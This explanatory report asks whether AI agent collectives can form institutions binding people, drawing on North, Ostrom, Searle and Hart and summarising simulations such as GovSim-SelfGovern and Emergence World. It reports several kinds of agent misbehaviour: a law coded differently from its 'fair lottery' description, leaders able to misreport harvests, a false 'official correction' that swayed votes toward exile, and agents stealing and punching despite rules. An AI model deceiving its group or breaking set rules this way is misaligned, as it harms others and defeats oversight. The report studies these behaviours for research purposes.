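# Whether groups of AI agents can form institutions that bind people

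## What an institution is, and when it binds someone

An institution is a lasting set of shared rules, together with accepted ways to make, change and apply them. Money, marriage, parliaments and football leagues are all institutions that people made. Researchers have recently begun asking AI agents to make institutions too. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents in a simulated fishery draft laws as short computer programs, vote on them and live under the ones that pass. Outside such experiments, agents increasingly use tools, exchange messages and make decisions with lasting consequences. This raises the question of whether a group of AI agents could form its own institution, and whether that institution's rules could ever bind a person.

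### Agents, collectives and hosts

An AI agent is a language model (a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce more of it) run in a loop with memory and tools, so that it can take actions as well as write text. At each turn, the model receives a description of the situation and writes a reply. The surrounding software carries out any command in the reply, such as sending a message or paying an invoice, and passes the result back for the next turn. Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça (2026), in *Governing AI Agents with Democratic ‘Algorithmic Institutions’*, call the autonomy of such systems operational, meaning that developers design the agent, users set its purpose, and the agent then performs tasks without further human intervention. An agent can be autonomous in this modest sense without having any purposes of its own.

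An agent collective consists of several AI agents whose actions depend on one another through shared messages, records or resources. Five agents that draw on one budget are a collective, but a thousand customer-service agents are not if each answers one caller and they share nothing. If the agents' actions did not depend on one another, a common rule would have nothing to govern.

The host is whoever runs the computers and software on which the agents act, and can change or stop them. It may be a laboratory, a company or a private person, and need not be the developer who trained the model or the user who set the task. Human lawgivers have no comparable power. A government can punish a citizen who breaks its law, but a host can make the breach impossible, delete every memory of the vote that produced the law, or end the society by closing a program.

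### Rules that constrain behaviour

The economic historian Douglass North gives the best-known short definition in *Transaction Costs, Institutions, and Economic Performance*, where he calls institutions "the rules of the game in a society". In his Nobel lecture, *Economic Performance through Time* (1993), he divides these rules into formal constraints such as constitutions and laws, informal constraints such as norms and conventions, and the ways people enforce both. The players of the game are organisations, such as firms, political parties, churches and cooperatives. In everyday speech, people also call a university an institution, and some philosophers use the word for certain organisations too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Institutions* gives the English language as a clear example of an institution that is not an organisation. In North's terms, a group of agents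 with a name, a leader and a division of labour is so far only an organisation. It has an institution once its members follow rules that somebody enforces.

*Institutions* (North, 1991) describes how villagers can trade at low cost with few formal safeguards because they know one another well. A farmer who sells bad grain, for example, will meet the buyer again next week. People usually benefit from cooperating when the same few deal with one another repeatedly and know how each has behaved before. Cooperation is harder to sustain among many strangers who meet once. Long-distance merchants partly solved this problem by shutting out traders who broke agreements, but as exchange grew more impersonal, ostracism was no longer enough and trade came to need impersonal enforcement of contracts.

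For a group of agents, North's account would therefore require repeated dealings, some record of past conduct, and penalties that alter what an agent does next. Penalties are hard to arrange for an agent whose memory the host clears after every task, because it won't remember them in the next one. The account requires little of the agents' inner lives. North gives a large role to beliefs, or "mental models", which people use to interpret their surroundings and estimate what an action will bring them, but these matter in his theory because they guide choices. Any internal process that tracked the consequences of breaking a rule could plausibly guide a machine's choices in the same way.

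North defines institutions as "humanly devised" constraints. Read strictly, this excludes laws that agents write but includes laws that a host writes for them. He was writing about economic history, where only humans had devised institutions, so he probably didn't intend "humanly" as a limit. His remark that formal rules generally serve whoever has the bargaining power to create them applies more easily to simulations, where the host has most of that power.

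The political scientist Elinor Ostrom set a stricter test for what counts as a rule in *Governing the Commons* (1990), her study of people who manage fisheries, forests and irrigation canals together. She defined institutions as sets of working rules, meaning the rules people actually use, monitor and enforce when they choose what to do. By her test, something counts as a rule only if most of the people it affects know of it and expect others to watch for breaches and punish them. Each participant must also know that the others know of it.

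Ostrom sorts rules, such as those for a shared irrigation canal, into three levels. Operational rules settle daily matters, such as when a farmer may take water and who keeps watch. Collective-choice rules govern how the farmers, or officials, make and change the operational rules, such as by voting at a meeting. Constitutional rules determine who may take part in that process and how the participants design it. Rules at the deeper levels are usually harder to change, which makes people's expectations about the levels above more stable. People who have no authority to reorganise themselves live in what Ostrom calls a single-tier world, where they can only choose good strategies within rules that others have given them.

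Many agent simulations are single-tier worlds in this sense. Agents that only decide how much to harvest under fixed limits are choosing strategies. If they can vote to change the limits, they are operating at the collective-choice level, and if they can also change who votes or what majority a law needs, they are operating at the constitutional level. All of these levels still run on the host's code. Ostrom likens her nested rules to nested computer languages, where what can be done at a higher level depends on the software at that level, the software below it and the hardware. Her comparison is an analogy when applied to farmers, but it is close to a literal description of the agents' situation.

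Her test also separates rules on paper from rules in use, or working rules. Working rules may follow the formal law, fill its gaps, or grant rights in practice that contradict it. The legal scholar Daniel Cole distinguishes legal rules that are the working rules, those that become working rules in combination with publicly known norms, and those that have little or no relation to what people do. *Concluding thoughts* objects to the contrast between paper and use because not every written rule is a dead letter. It prefers Ostrom's 2005 definition, in which working rules are those that participants would cite to explain and justify their actions to one another.

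That later definition suits people better than it suits language models. A model with a constitution in front of it can cite the relevant article whether or not the article influenced what it did. The 1990 definition is harder to satisfy by talk alone because it requires monitoring and enforcement. It also refers to what participants know. A model may not know anything in the full sense, but an experimenter can still test for the behaviour that such knowledge would produce by telling the agents that nobody is watching any more and seeing whether compliance falls.

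### Rules that create rights and duties

North and Ostrom were explaining conduct, whereas the philosopher John Searle wanted to explain how things like property and presidents can exist at all. Searle (2007), in *What Is an Institution?*, defines an institution as a collectively accepted system of rules that enables people to create institutional facts, typically with the form "X counts as Y in context C". In his standard example, a piece of printed paper (X) counts as twenty dollars (Y) in the United States (C). Searle (2015), in *Status functions and institutional facts*, points out that the paper buys things only because people accept it as money, whereas a knife cuts because of its physical structure. The new status brings rights, duties and permissions, which give people reasons to act that do not depend on what they want. For example, someone who has promised to help a friend move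 house has a reason to turn up even if they no longer want to.

Searle argues that driving on the right is not an institution in the sense that money is one, because the rule regulates something people could do anyway and does not create rights and duties as property does. He was answering Frank Hindriks and Francesco Guala, who had tried to combine his theory with one that treats institutions as equilibria, patterns of behaviour from which nobody gains by departing alone. If a stable equilibrium is enough, then AI agents that settle into a pattern of taking turns have an institution, whatever they believe. Searle objects that an equilibrium cannot create an obligation. Drivers keep to the right because other drivers do, but a promise obliges the person who made it even if most people break theirs. This objection is persuasive about obligation, but it is a weaker reason for refusing to call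 the agents' turn-taking an "institution", and Searle himself concedes that the word does not matter as long as one sees the difference.

Searle's own account requires the most of participants' minds. In *The Construction of Social Reality*, Searle (1995) says that money and governments exist only because people believe they exist. He also holds that a belief must be able to become conscious, even when the person isn't thinking about it. The acceptance must also be collective, and Smit and Buekens (2023) note that Searle does not think it reduces to each member's separate recognition. If he is right and AI agents are not conscious, their parliament cannot accept anything, even if its votes are orderly. A philosopher who thinks that beliefs depend on how a system functions will reject the link between belief and consciousness. A record of agents voting could not settle that disagreement, because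 both sides can agree on everything in the record.

However, on Searle's account, only those who do the accepting need beliefs. The X in the formula can be anything, such as a piece of paper that counts as money or a painted line that counts as the goal line. So people could agree that the outcome of a vote among AI agents counts as a decision, even if the agents had no beliefs.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart asked what turns a set of social rules into a legal system. In the chapter *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules* of *The Concept of Law* (1961), he starts with a small community that has only primary rules, which tell people what they must and must not do. A close-knit group in a stable environment can live like this. In a larger or less settled group, nobody can resolve doubts about what the rules are or change them deliberately, and quarrels over whether someone has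 broken one may never end. Secondary rules, which are rules about the primary rules, fix these problems. A rule of recognition identifies which rules belong to the group, rules of change empower someone to introduce and repeal rules, and rules of adjudication empower someone to decide whether a rule has been broken. An amateur football league has simple versions of all three in its current rulebook, the annual meeting that may amend it, and the referee.

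Hart's account requires more than a shared file of laws, a voting procedure and one agent acting as judge, which an engineer could give a group of agents in an afternoon. He says that writing the rules down is an important step, but what counts is that the group acknowledges the writing as the proper way to settle doubts about them. At least some members must take what he calls the internal point of view, using the rules as standards for their own and other people's conduct. In his example of a traffic light, an observer who has watched a street for long enough can predict that cars will stop when the light turns red, while the drivers treat the red light as a reason to stop and to blame those who don't.

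It is contested whether AI agents can be conscious in Searle's sense, and less clear whether they can take Hart's internal point of view. Hart explicitly separates having an obligation from feeling compelled, so his account does not obviously require feelings. People express the internal point of view through criticism, demands and admissions of fault, and language models can write all three. But the models learned to do so from text by people who held that point of view, so a transcript alone can't show whether a model holds a standard or only reproduces the talk of those who do. Better evidence would be an agent following the standard when doing so sets back its other goals and the rule's wording is no longer in its context.

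### Four grades of effect on people

None of these accounts defines what a rule made by agents would mean for people, so this report uses four terms. An *in-world rule* governs only the agents inside a simulation, because the host's software applies it. An *outside effect* is a change the agents cause for people outside the collective without a rule those people are expected to obey, as when trading agents move a market price. A rule is *binding in practice* if people follow it because the consequences of refusing are too severe, whatever its legal standing. A rule or decision is *legally binding* if a court or public authority will enforce it.

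The line between the last two is close to one Hart drew using the example of a gunman who orders a man to hand over his money. The victim *was obliged* to pay, since he expected to be shot otherwise, but he did not *have an obligation* to pay. Hart adds two qualifications that help define "costs too much". A threat to pinch someone does not oblige him to hand over his wallet, because the harm is trivial compared with the loss, and neither does a threat he has no reason to believe.

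A legal obligation can remain even when there is no prospect of punishment. A man who has bribed the court to escape punishment for avoiding military service still has a legal duty to report for it. The phrase "will enforce" in the definition of legally binding should therefore be read as describing the settled practice of courts and authorities, not as predicting what will happen to each offender.

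A housing cooperative can illustrate all four grades. Suppose sixty households own a block of flats together, and its yard has sixty parking spaces. The members want a rule that allows each household one car in the yard, with a fine of 50 euros for each breach. Before the vote, one member tries the rule out in a computer model, where simulated cars park only where the program lets them. The members then vote for the rule, and households move their second cars to the street, which leaves fewer spaces for neighbours from other buildings. It later emerges that too few members attended the meeting, so the vote was void under the cooperative's bylaws. By then the caretaker has set the gate to admit one registered car per household, and everyone puts up with it. A year later, enough members attend a meeting and pass the rule properly, and the country's courts enforce such bylaws.

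| Stage | Who must obey | What refusal costs | Who can overrule the rule | Who can leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer model: in-world rule | Only the simulated cars | Nothing, as the program allows no refusal | Whoever runs the model | No person is inside it |
| Crowded street: outside effect | No neighbour | Neighbours have no rule to refuse, but lose time looking for a space | The members; the city can also regulate the street | Neighbours, by moving away or giving up their cars |
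| Void vote, working gate: binding in practice | Nobody in law, though members comply | A nightly search for a space, or a lawsuit | A court, the members, or in practice whoever controls the gate | Members, by selling their share |
| Valid vote: legally binding | Members, and tenants whose leases include the rule | 50 euros per breach, which a court will order them to pay | A later meeting, a court or the legislature | Members, by selling, though they still owe past fines |

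The yard and the gate did not change between the void vote and the valid one. The difference is in how the rule was made, which matters because the bylaws and the country's law make a rule's validity depend on it. The cooperative could not have secured the courts' help just by voting for it, even unanimously.

A rule can meet a later grade without meeting the earlier ones. If the gate broke, nobody collected fines, and half the households went back to keeping two cars in the yard, the rule would still be legally binding but would bind hardly anyone in practice. How strongly a rule binds people also depends on how easily they can leave. A visitor who dislikes the rule can easily park elsewhere, so its hold on visitors is weak, while a family that would have to sell its home has far less choice. A household that has only one car and would never have used a second space complies without giving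 anything up or being pressured.

### Forming an institution and binding people are separate matters

Whether AI agents can form an institution depends on their relations with one another, namely whether they share rules, apply them, can change them and, on Searle's view, accept them. Their power to bind people depends on circumstances outside the group, including what a person would lose by refusing, who controls access and what the courts recognise.

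Showing that agents can form an institution therefore doesn't show that it can bind people. Suppose the agents in a simulation have a constitution, elections, judges and effective penalties, and so meet even Hart's requirements. Their rule of recognition might be that whatever passes the vote is law, but a human judge uses a different rule. In Hart's next chapter, *The Foundations of a Legal System*, the accepted rule of recognition gives officials and private persons authoritative criteria for identifying the rules that impose obligations on them. Unless the human judge's criteria refer in some way to the agents' vote, the judge has no reason to apply its result to people outside the simulation. The simulation's host can also ignore the vote and would lose only the experiment.

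Under some definitions, AI agents easily qualify as institutions. Almeida and colleagues hold that algorithms are already institutions insofar as they provide rules that structure interaction and influence how resources are distributed, and that AI agents increasingly act as both institutions and actors. This view draws attention to a real form of power. A single agent that screens loan applications shapes what applicants can do, and they may well have to adapt to its criteria. But it does so without a collective or any agreement among agents. Calling the agent an institution also doesn't establish that its criteria are binding in practice or in law. That depends on whether applicants can go to another lender and whose authority backs the refusal.

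Even if a group of AI agents cannot form an institution, its decisions could still bind people. Suppose Searle is right and software cannot accept anything. The cooperative's members could still resolve that, from next year, the allocation of parking spaces that a group of AI agents votes for counts as the cooperative's own. If the law allows them to delegate the decision this way, a member who parks in the wrong space owes the 50 euros regardless of his views on machine minds.

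## How agents write and vote on laws in a simulated fishery

In September 2026 Gregory Rehm, a researcher at Meta, released GovSim-SelfGovern, the simulated fishery used in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*. Its agents write laws that apply only within the simulation. These laws can cap catches, impose taxes, pay out welfare and expel members. In Ostrom's terms, the agents work at the collective-choice level. They have almost no power at the constitutional level, because they can expel a voter but cannot change the majority rule or the checks that every law must pass.

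### Fishing without laws

Rehm built on GovSim, short for Governance of the Commons Simulation, which Piatti, Jin and colleagues introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024). In its fishery, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately chooses a catch. The program carries out all five choices at once and publishes them, and the agents then talk freely. The remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit. If the stock falls below five tons, the fishery collapses permanently.

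An agent in GovSim can suggest that everyone take ten tons, and the others can agree, but any of them can still take thirty the next month. The agreement may become a norm but not a law, because the agents have no procedure for making laws and no means of enforcing them.

Talking helped the agents conserve the resource. When Piatti and colleagues prevented the more successful models from talking, overuse rose by about 22%. But even with GPT-4o, the best of the fifteen models, the resource survived the full twelve months in only 53.3% of runs, and with more than half of the models it lasted less than two months on average. When the researchers added a greedy newcomer to groups of GPT-4o agents after three months, the survival rate fell to 33.3%. In one run the older members persuaded the newcomer to catch less, and persuasion was the only method open to them. These models are now several generations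 old, so the survival rates are mainly of historical interest.

*Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) added elections to the same kind of fishery. At the start of each cycle, four candidates publish plans for managing the lake, the other agents vote, and the candidate with the most votes leads. The leader opens the discussion and alone sees the true harvest figures, which it may misreport. Across 640 runs, groups with elected leaders caught 55.4% more fish in total than leaderless groups and lasted 128.6% longer.

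Much of this gain came from having a leader at all. Groups that held elections caught 16.7% more than groups under a fixed leader. In the eight-agent runs with GPT-4o and honest agents, the total catch was 221 under a permanent leader prompted to care about the group, compared with an average of 179 under elected leaders and 101 under a permanent leader prompted to compete. Elections seem to have helped mainly by keeping bad leaders out. However, each agent still chose its own catch, so no vote could stop anyone from overfishing.

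### From proposal to law

GovSim-SelfGovern again has five agents, and a game lasts up to twelve rounds. In each round, the agents choose their catches and then discuss what to do. An agent may then propose one law, written as a short Python function that reads and changes the state of the fishery. A law can alter each agent's catch cap, its savings, the common treasury, the penalty for exceeding a cap, the maximum number of members, and whether a given agent is still in the game. By default, the software confiscates everything an agent catches above its cap. A law exiles an agent by setting that agent's "active" field to false.

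The host's software next runs the proposal in a sandbox, a closed copy of the fishery where code can do no lasting harm. A law must not create or destroy resources, so all changes to the savings accounts and the treasury must add up to zero. It also must not overdraw the treasury, set a catch limit so low that an agent is certain to starve, or remove the last member. If a proposal fails these checks, its author receives the error message and has two chances to fix the proposal.

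Proposals that pass go to a vote. Each voter sees the law's name, its author, a one-sentence summary written by the same language model that plays the agents, and a list of what the law changed in the test run. Voters do not see the code itself during the games. If a majority approves, the software runs the law every round until the agents repeal or amend it.

Earlier simulations mostly expressed rules in ordinary language. Either the simulation didn't enforce these rules, or a program translated each one into one of a few enforceable actions, so whoever wrote that program decided which laws were possible. Laws written as code need no translation, though Rehm still decided which fields a law could access.

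A law written as code can still differ from its description. One agent described its law as a fair lottery for choosing who would leave, but the function ranked members by how long they had been in the game. Another law topped up the savings of poor agents without taking the money from the treasury. It passed the sandbox test because nobody was poor at the time, and the agents enacted it. Whenever the law later paid someone, the software detected resources appearing from nowhere and cancelled the payment. By Ostrom's test, this was a rule on paper only, even though a computer ran it every round.

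### How many agents the lake can feed

One equation governs the fish:

$$S_{t+1} = \min(2R_t,\; C_{t+1})$$

Here $S_{t+1}$ is the stock at the start of the next round, $C_{t+1}$ is the lake's capacity in that round, and $R_t$ is the number of fish left after this round's harvest, or zero if the agents try to take more than there are. The remaining fish double in number, up to the lake's capacity.

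Each agent needs seven fish per round, so five agents need 35. An agent that catches fewer than seven makes up the difference from its savings, and if those run out, it starves and leaves the game for good. The lake holds at most 100 fish. If the agents take 35 from a full lake, the remaining 65 double and refill it to capacity, so the agents can repeat this forever. They could take up to 50 and the lake would still be full the next round.

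If the lake's capacity is 56, the same catch of 35 leaves 21 fish, which regrow to 42. Another catch of 35 leaves 7, which regrow to 14, too few to feed five agents in the next round. Four agents need only 28, which leaves 28 fish to regrow to 56, so they can keep fishing indefinitely.

A group can take half the stock each round without shrinking it, so a stock of $S$ supports $S/14$ agents, which is four agents at 56, three at 42 and one at 14. If the group waits two rounds before reducing its numbers, it may have to lose four members instead of one to hold the stock steady.

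Rehm ran the game at three levels of scarcity. Under abundance, the lake's capacity stays at 100. Under "duress" it declines to 65. Average supply over the whole game then exactly equals what five agents need, so the group can survive only by saving some of the early surplus. Under "fatal" scarcity the capacity falls from 100 to 56 in steps of at most 15. If five agents take seven fish each, the lake will still be full when its capacity reaches 56, but the stock will then fall to 42 and then to 14. To avoid this, the group needs resources stored outside the lake or fewer agents to feed.

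### Laws helped when there was enough fish

Eight language models from the Claude, GPT, Qwen and Mistral families took part, and in each run one model played all five agents. Each model played five runs per condition, making 40 runs per condition. The runs used matched random seeds, the starting numbers that fix a program's chance events, so that Rehm could compare them fairly. Groups in the "no laws" condition could still talk.

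| Lake | Who makes laws | Runs that ended intact |
|---|---|---|
| Abundance | Nobody | 52.5% |
| Abundance | Majority vote | 75.0% |
| Duress | Nobody | 5.0% |
| Duress | Majority vote | 5.0% |
| Fatal scarcity | Nobody | 0.0% |
| Fatal scarcity | Majority vote | 2.5% |
| Fatal scarcity | Majority vote, with extended reasoning | 27.5% |
| Fatal scarcity | Majority vote, with 100 units in the treasury | 27.5% |
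| Fatal scarcity | One dictator | 15.0% |

A run counts as "intact" if it lasts all twelve rounds and nobody starves. Exiles do not count against it, so a run can be intact even if the group expels four members and only one remains.

The gain under abundance is plausible but not firmly established. On its own, the comparison has a p-value of .035, so a difference at least this large would occur about 3.5% of the time if laws had no effect. But Rehm made six such comparisons, which makes a chance finding more likely, and the p-value corrected for this is .211, well above the customary threshold of .05. The gain was also uneven across models. Claude Haiku 4.5 accounted for four of the net gain of nine intact runs, while Mistral Small 4 did worse with laws than without them. GPT-5.4 Nano improved by one run although its agents never enacted a law, so legislation cannot explain the whole difference.

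Under fatal scarcity, extended reasoning and a stocked treasury produced the same rate of success in different ways. With extended reasoning, where the model writes out a longer chain of working before it answers, all eleven intact runs involved cutting the membership, and the runs that reached the last round had only about two members left on average. With the treasury, ten of the eleven intact runs kept all five agents. This was possible because a lake of 56 falls seven fish short of what five agents need each round, and the treasury's 100 units can cover that gap for fourteen rounds, longer than the game lasts.

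The treasury helped only groups that passed laws to spend it. Qwen 3.5 Flash succeeded in all five of its runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mistral Large 3 in three each, and the other five models in none. GPT-5.4 Nano's agents proposed no laws and left the money unspent.

### Why the agents rejected laws that could have saved them

The agents often proposed exile but rarely ratified it. Across the three levels of scarcity, without extended reasoning or a treasury, they voted on 2,171 valid proposals and ratified 531. Catch limits made up almost half of the proposals and passed 35.4% of the time. Welfare laws made up 29.5% and passed 23.4% of the time. Exile laws whose preview named a victim made up 16.9%, but only six of the 366 (1.6%) passed.

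Self-interest explains part of this. Agents almost always wrote exile laws in general terms, such as removing whoever had been in the game longest, and only learned from the preview whom the law would catch. When it caught others, authors voted for their own bill 66% of the time, but when it caught the author this fell to 19%. (These figures come from the fatal-scarcity runs without extended reasoning.)

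Under fatal scarcity with ordinary majority voting, agents usually rejected bills to exile named members, even when they would be spared themselves. Spared agents voted for these bills 18% of the time, compared with 6% for agents due to leave. Of the 118 bills that named members to exile, 91 would have removed at least two at once, and only one of those 91 passed. Its author, a Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent, was one of the four members it removed, and three of the four voted for it. The run in which it passed was the only one of the 40 to end intact.

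Letting one agent enact laws alone did not fix the problem. That agent enacted every exile law it proposed, but only 15% of runs ended intact. The dictators also passed fewer laws per run than the majority did (3.27 against 3.73), so this test doesn't isolate the effect of concentrated power. Timing may have mattered more. All seven runs whose first removal came in the first three rounds ended intact, compared with one of the six whose first removal came in the seventh round or later. The sample is small, and groups that act early may already be in better shape, but the stock equation gives an independent reason to expect delay to do harm.

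### What the ballot showed

Exile laws passed more often when the removal depended on a condition that was not yet true, such as the stock falling below 60% of capacity. The sandbox tests a law against the lake's current state, so the test run removed nobody and the ballot listed no victim. These deferred exile laws passed 7.1% of the time in the ordinary games. With extended reasoning under fatal scarcity, 55.6% of them passed, compared with 12.9% of the exile laws that named a victim.

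In one run, five agents using Qwen 3.5 122B unanimously passed a law whose preview marked them all as active. Two rounds later, the law removed four of them. The remaining agent reached the end of the game without starving, so the run counts as intact.

These laws may have differed from the others in more than their timing. To isolate the effect of timing, Rehm took one law from the game logs and replayed the vote on it. He changed the stock level that triggered an agent's removal, so that the removal happened either at once, with the victim named on the ballot, or in some future crisis. He also tested harmless versions of both, which raised the same agent's catch limit instead of expelling it. Across 2,382 usable ballots in all versions, the agents approved the expulsion law 8.3% of the time when removal was immediate and 54.7% when it was deferred. The harmless versions won 60.1% and 63.0%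 approval, respectively. Expulsion therefore lowered approval by about 52 percentage points in the immediate version and 8 in the deferred one.

The voters had noticed the removal. It was in the ballot summary, and voters mentioned it in two thirds of the reasons they gave on deferred ballots. When they saw the full code instead of the summary, they mentioned it in 80% of the reasons. Approval fell for both versions, to 4.2% and 35.4%, but a large gap remained.

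Deferral both postpones the removal and leaves out the name, so a follow-up experiment varied these separately:

| | Ballot gives no name | Ballot names the victim |
|---|---|---|
| Removal now | 15.0% | 9.3% |
| Removal in a later crisis | 55.0% | 33.0% |

Postponing the removal made a larger difference than naming the victim, which mattered mostly when the victim was the voter. In the postponed version, naming the victim cut approval from 53.8% to 15.3% when the voter was to be removed, but only from 56.1% to 50.6% when it was another agent.

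Rehm concludes that the form in which a choice is presented affects agents' votes more than their ethical beliefs do. The replay doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because the deferred law differs in substance as well as in form. It removes someone only if the stock falls to ten fish, which may never happen, and a voter can accept that risk while rejecting certain exile without contradiction. Across all the games, someone was later removed in 28 of the 31 cases where agents enacted an exile law that named a victim, but in only 24 of the 66 where they enacted a deferred one.

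The deferred law in the replay, which won more than half the votes, would also have taken effect too late to save any agent. If a single agent ate seven of the ten remaining fish, the other three would regrow to six by the time the law took effect, too few to sustain even one agent.

### How a short note changed the vote

A separate experiment held the law and its timing fixed, with the law removing one named agent immediately. Across 5,760 ballots, the experiment varied the scarcity, which agent would be removed, the model's reasoning mode and a note at the top of the voter's instructions. Under fatal scarcity with no note, agents accepted their own removal on 34% of ballots. A note praising sacrifice for the community raised this to 91%, while a note telling the voter to put its own survival first lowered it to 2.5%.

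Rehm attributes this swing to a single sentence of framing, but each note is a short paragraph. The communal note also endorses exile and promises that communal survival will reward the sacrifice, so he treats its effect as an upper limit on what framing can do. Even so, the same models gave nearly opposite answers about the same law and lake, so it is hard to treat either figure as evidence of a settled disposition.

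Procedure also affected votes, in some cases more than harm did. One note required a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning before any exile. The law provided none of these, and the note reduced approval of removing another agent by 28 percentage points, compared with only 10 for a note explaining that the exiled agent would not survive. Under every note, voters reported an ethical concern on more than 90% of ballots, but the form asked them directly whether they saw one, so this shows little more than that they could identify a moral cost when prompted.

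In an exploratory test on one model, Qwen 3.5 Flash, Rehm searched for a message that would make agents vote for exile when fish were plentiful. The winning message was framed as an official correction and falsely claimed that the lake was failing, that the victim had consented and that support would follow the removal. Approval rose from 3 of 40 ballots to 37 of 40.

### Power over the ballot

These results show that whoever designs the ballot, which in a simulation is the host, has a lot of power, because they can change which laws pass without forbidding any of them or casting a vote.

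A preview of a law based only on today's fish stock doesn't show what the law would do in a crisis. The designer could also run each proposal against a bad year and list the agents it would remove. One version of the replayed law came close to this by including a truthful line that named the future victim. This disclosure reduced support, but 32.6% of voters still approved the law, so it could still pass.

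The designer also controls what the agents read before the proposal, so a vote count is weak evidence of what they would decide under other instructions. If the housing cooperative let agents allocate its parking spaces, a member who wanted to contest the result would need the full text the agents received as well as the tally.

In this fishery, the clearest ballots led agents to reject the laws they needed, which is a problem for a designer who wants the group to survive. The treasury did more to make that choice unnecessary than better previews, which cannot solve a shortage of fish. Under fatal scarcity, the treasury cut the share of proposals that were exile laws from 147 of 631 to 49 of 824.

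These results come from a single-author preprint on groups of five agents that shared one resource and could pass laws changing only a few things. All the agents in a run used the same model, so their votes were less independent than those of five people would be. Rehm notes that larger societies, private ballots, other voting thresholds or a power to amend the constitution might change the results. Whether any of the results would apply to people is a separate question.

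### Other simulated legislatures

Agents in other simulations have debated laws without having to live under them. *NomicLaw* (Hota and Jokinen, 2025) adapts Nomic, a game in which players amend the rules as they play. Its agents read a dilemma about AI regulation, and each proposes a rule, argues for it and votes for one of the proposals. An agent earns ten points if its rule wins and five if it ties. No software then carries out the winning rule, so the agents decide only its wording.

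When ten different models played together, 30 of 120 rounds ended without a winner. Agents voted for themselves more often in groups of copies of one model, and Llama 2 did so in 87% of rounds. An agent in this game gains points by winning and loses nothing if the winning rule is bad, so its votes can measure persuasion and self-promotion, but not whether it would accept a law that left it worse off. *Democracy-in-Silico* (Srinivasan and Patapati, 2025) has a similar limit because its agents hold elections but, as Rehm points out, the results do not execute anything.

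*Law in Silico* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) simulates agents who live under laws but do not vote on them. One company and three labourers share an isolated town. The company can cut wages or demand overtime, and the labourers can negotiate, sue or strike. A separate legislature, also run by a language model, reviews the lawsuits and writes new laws, which model-run courts and enforcers apply. A labourer can prompt a new law by suing, but has no say in its content. Another model referees the outcome of each action, so a law's effect depends on how a model interprets it, whereas in Rehm's fishery the law is itself the program.

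Labourers averaged 67.5 on a measure of welfare when laws could develop and 58.8 when there were none. This difference is suggestive at best, because each setting had only six runs and the results varied widely between them. Whenever the legislature closed one loophole, the company looked for another way to exploit the workers. In a corrupt version of the town, where 70% of the rulings and laws that favoured labourers were flipped to favour the company, labourers filed about half as many lawsuits, while the company's own lawsuits rose from 0.8 to 4.3 per run.

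## How agent societies govern themselves over days and weeks

Games of GovSim-SelfGovern are short, and the agents do little besides fish, talk and legislate. Other researchers have placed agents in larger worlds, with buildings, possessions and neighbours, and run them for longer, in one case 15 days. Longer runs can show whether agents obey a law after passing it, and whether the law changed anything.

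### A tax law in Minecraft

In *Project Sid*, Ahn, Becker and colleagues (2024) ran an early experiment of this kind in Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and build things. Twenty-five agents lived under a written constitution that taxed 20% of their possessions. Every two minutes, they received a signal and had 20 seconds to put items into a community chest.

Each run lasted twenty minutes, and the constitution could change halfway through. The agents first gave their opinions of it, and a separate "election manager" agent turned these opinions into amendments. The agents then voted on each one, and the manager wrote the winning amendments into the constitution.

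Before the change, the agents paid about 20% in tax on average, although there were no police. In one run the new constitution lowered the rate to between 5% and 10%, and payments fell to about 9%. When the researchers froze the constitution, so that agents could complain about it but not change it, payments stayed the same. This suggests that the agents paid what the constitution required, and that arguments about tax affected payments mainly by changing the constitution.

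The experimenters supplied almost everything else, including the tax, the voting procedure and the election manager. They also added three "influencers" to each run, who argued either for or against taxation. They instructed one anti-tax influencer to believe that 20% was far too high and that the rate should be around 5–10%, the range the voters then adopted. The experiment therefore showed an opinion passing from a prompt, through conversation and a vote, into a law that agents obeyed, but it didn't show agents devising a tax policy. Ahn and colleagues accept that agents built on models trained on human knowledge cannot show how democracy would arise from nothing.

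### Ten agents in a town

In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) lengthened the run from 20 minutes to 15 days. They work for Emergence AI, the start-up that built the simulated town they studied. The town has more than 40 locations, New York's current weather and access to live news. Agents have more than 120 tools, many of which work only in one place. To vote, for example, an agent has to go to the town hall.

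Each agent constantly loses energy and dies if it runs out. Recharging costs credits. Agents start with three credits each and can earn more by describing their achievements to the others, who vote on who deserves a grant. They can also give credits away or steal them. The town's rules forbid theft, violence, arson and deception, but the tools for punching, stealing and burning buildings still work. An agent faces only a written warning against breaking these rules, whereas the software blocks it from voting in the library.

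The town also starts with a constitution of five articles, which the agents can amend. A proposal passes if 70% of all agents support it, and its author counts as a supporter. With ten agents alive, a proposal therefore needs six votes besides its author's.

Akkil and colleagues ran five such towns with the same roles, rules and starting resources. In four of them, a single model played all ten agents: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5-mini. The fifth town mixed all four models. The researchers mostly chose cheaper versions to limit costs, and they ran Grok without extended reasoning, so the results can't be used to rank the companies' best models.

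| Town | Alive after 15 days | Voting | New constitutional articles | Punches, thefts and arson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour | 32 | None |
| Grok | 0 | Few proposals, high approval | 0 | Frequent until the population died |
| Gemini | 10 | Moderate number of votes, 55–85% in favour | 12 | Rising throughout |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Proposals but no votes | 0 | Few |
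| Mixed | 3 | Most activity, about 55% in favour | 15 | 237 |

In the Grok town, violence began within hours. An agent named Blackbox punched one named Anchor, who hit back, and by the end of the first day five agents had broken the rules. The experimenters' role descriptions encouraged some of this by telling Blackbox to take what it could and Anchor to use physical confrontation. But the Claude agents received the same descriptions and committed no such crimes. All the Grok agents were dead within four days. Agents in this town die only by running out of energy or by a vote to remove them, so a punch cannot kill. Theft can kill indirectly, because a victim without credits cannot recharge.

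All ten Gemini agents survived, and their votes fell in the range that Akkil and colleagues consider healthy, with enough agreement to pass laws and enough dissent to suggest deliberation. But they still kept committing crimes until the last day. The GPT-5-mini agents committed few crimes, but they never voted on the proposals before them, and all of them died.

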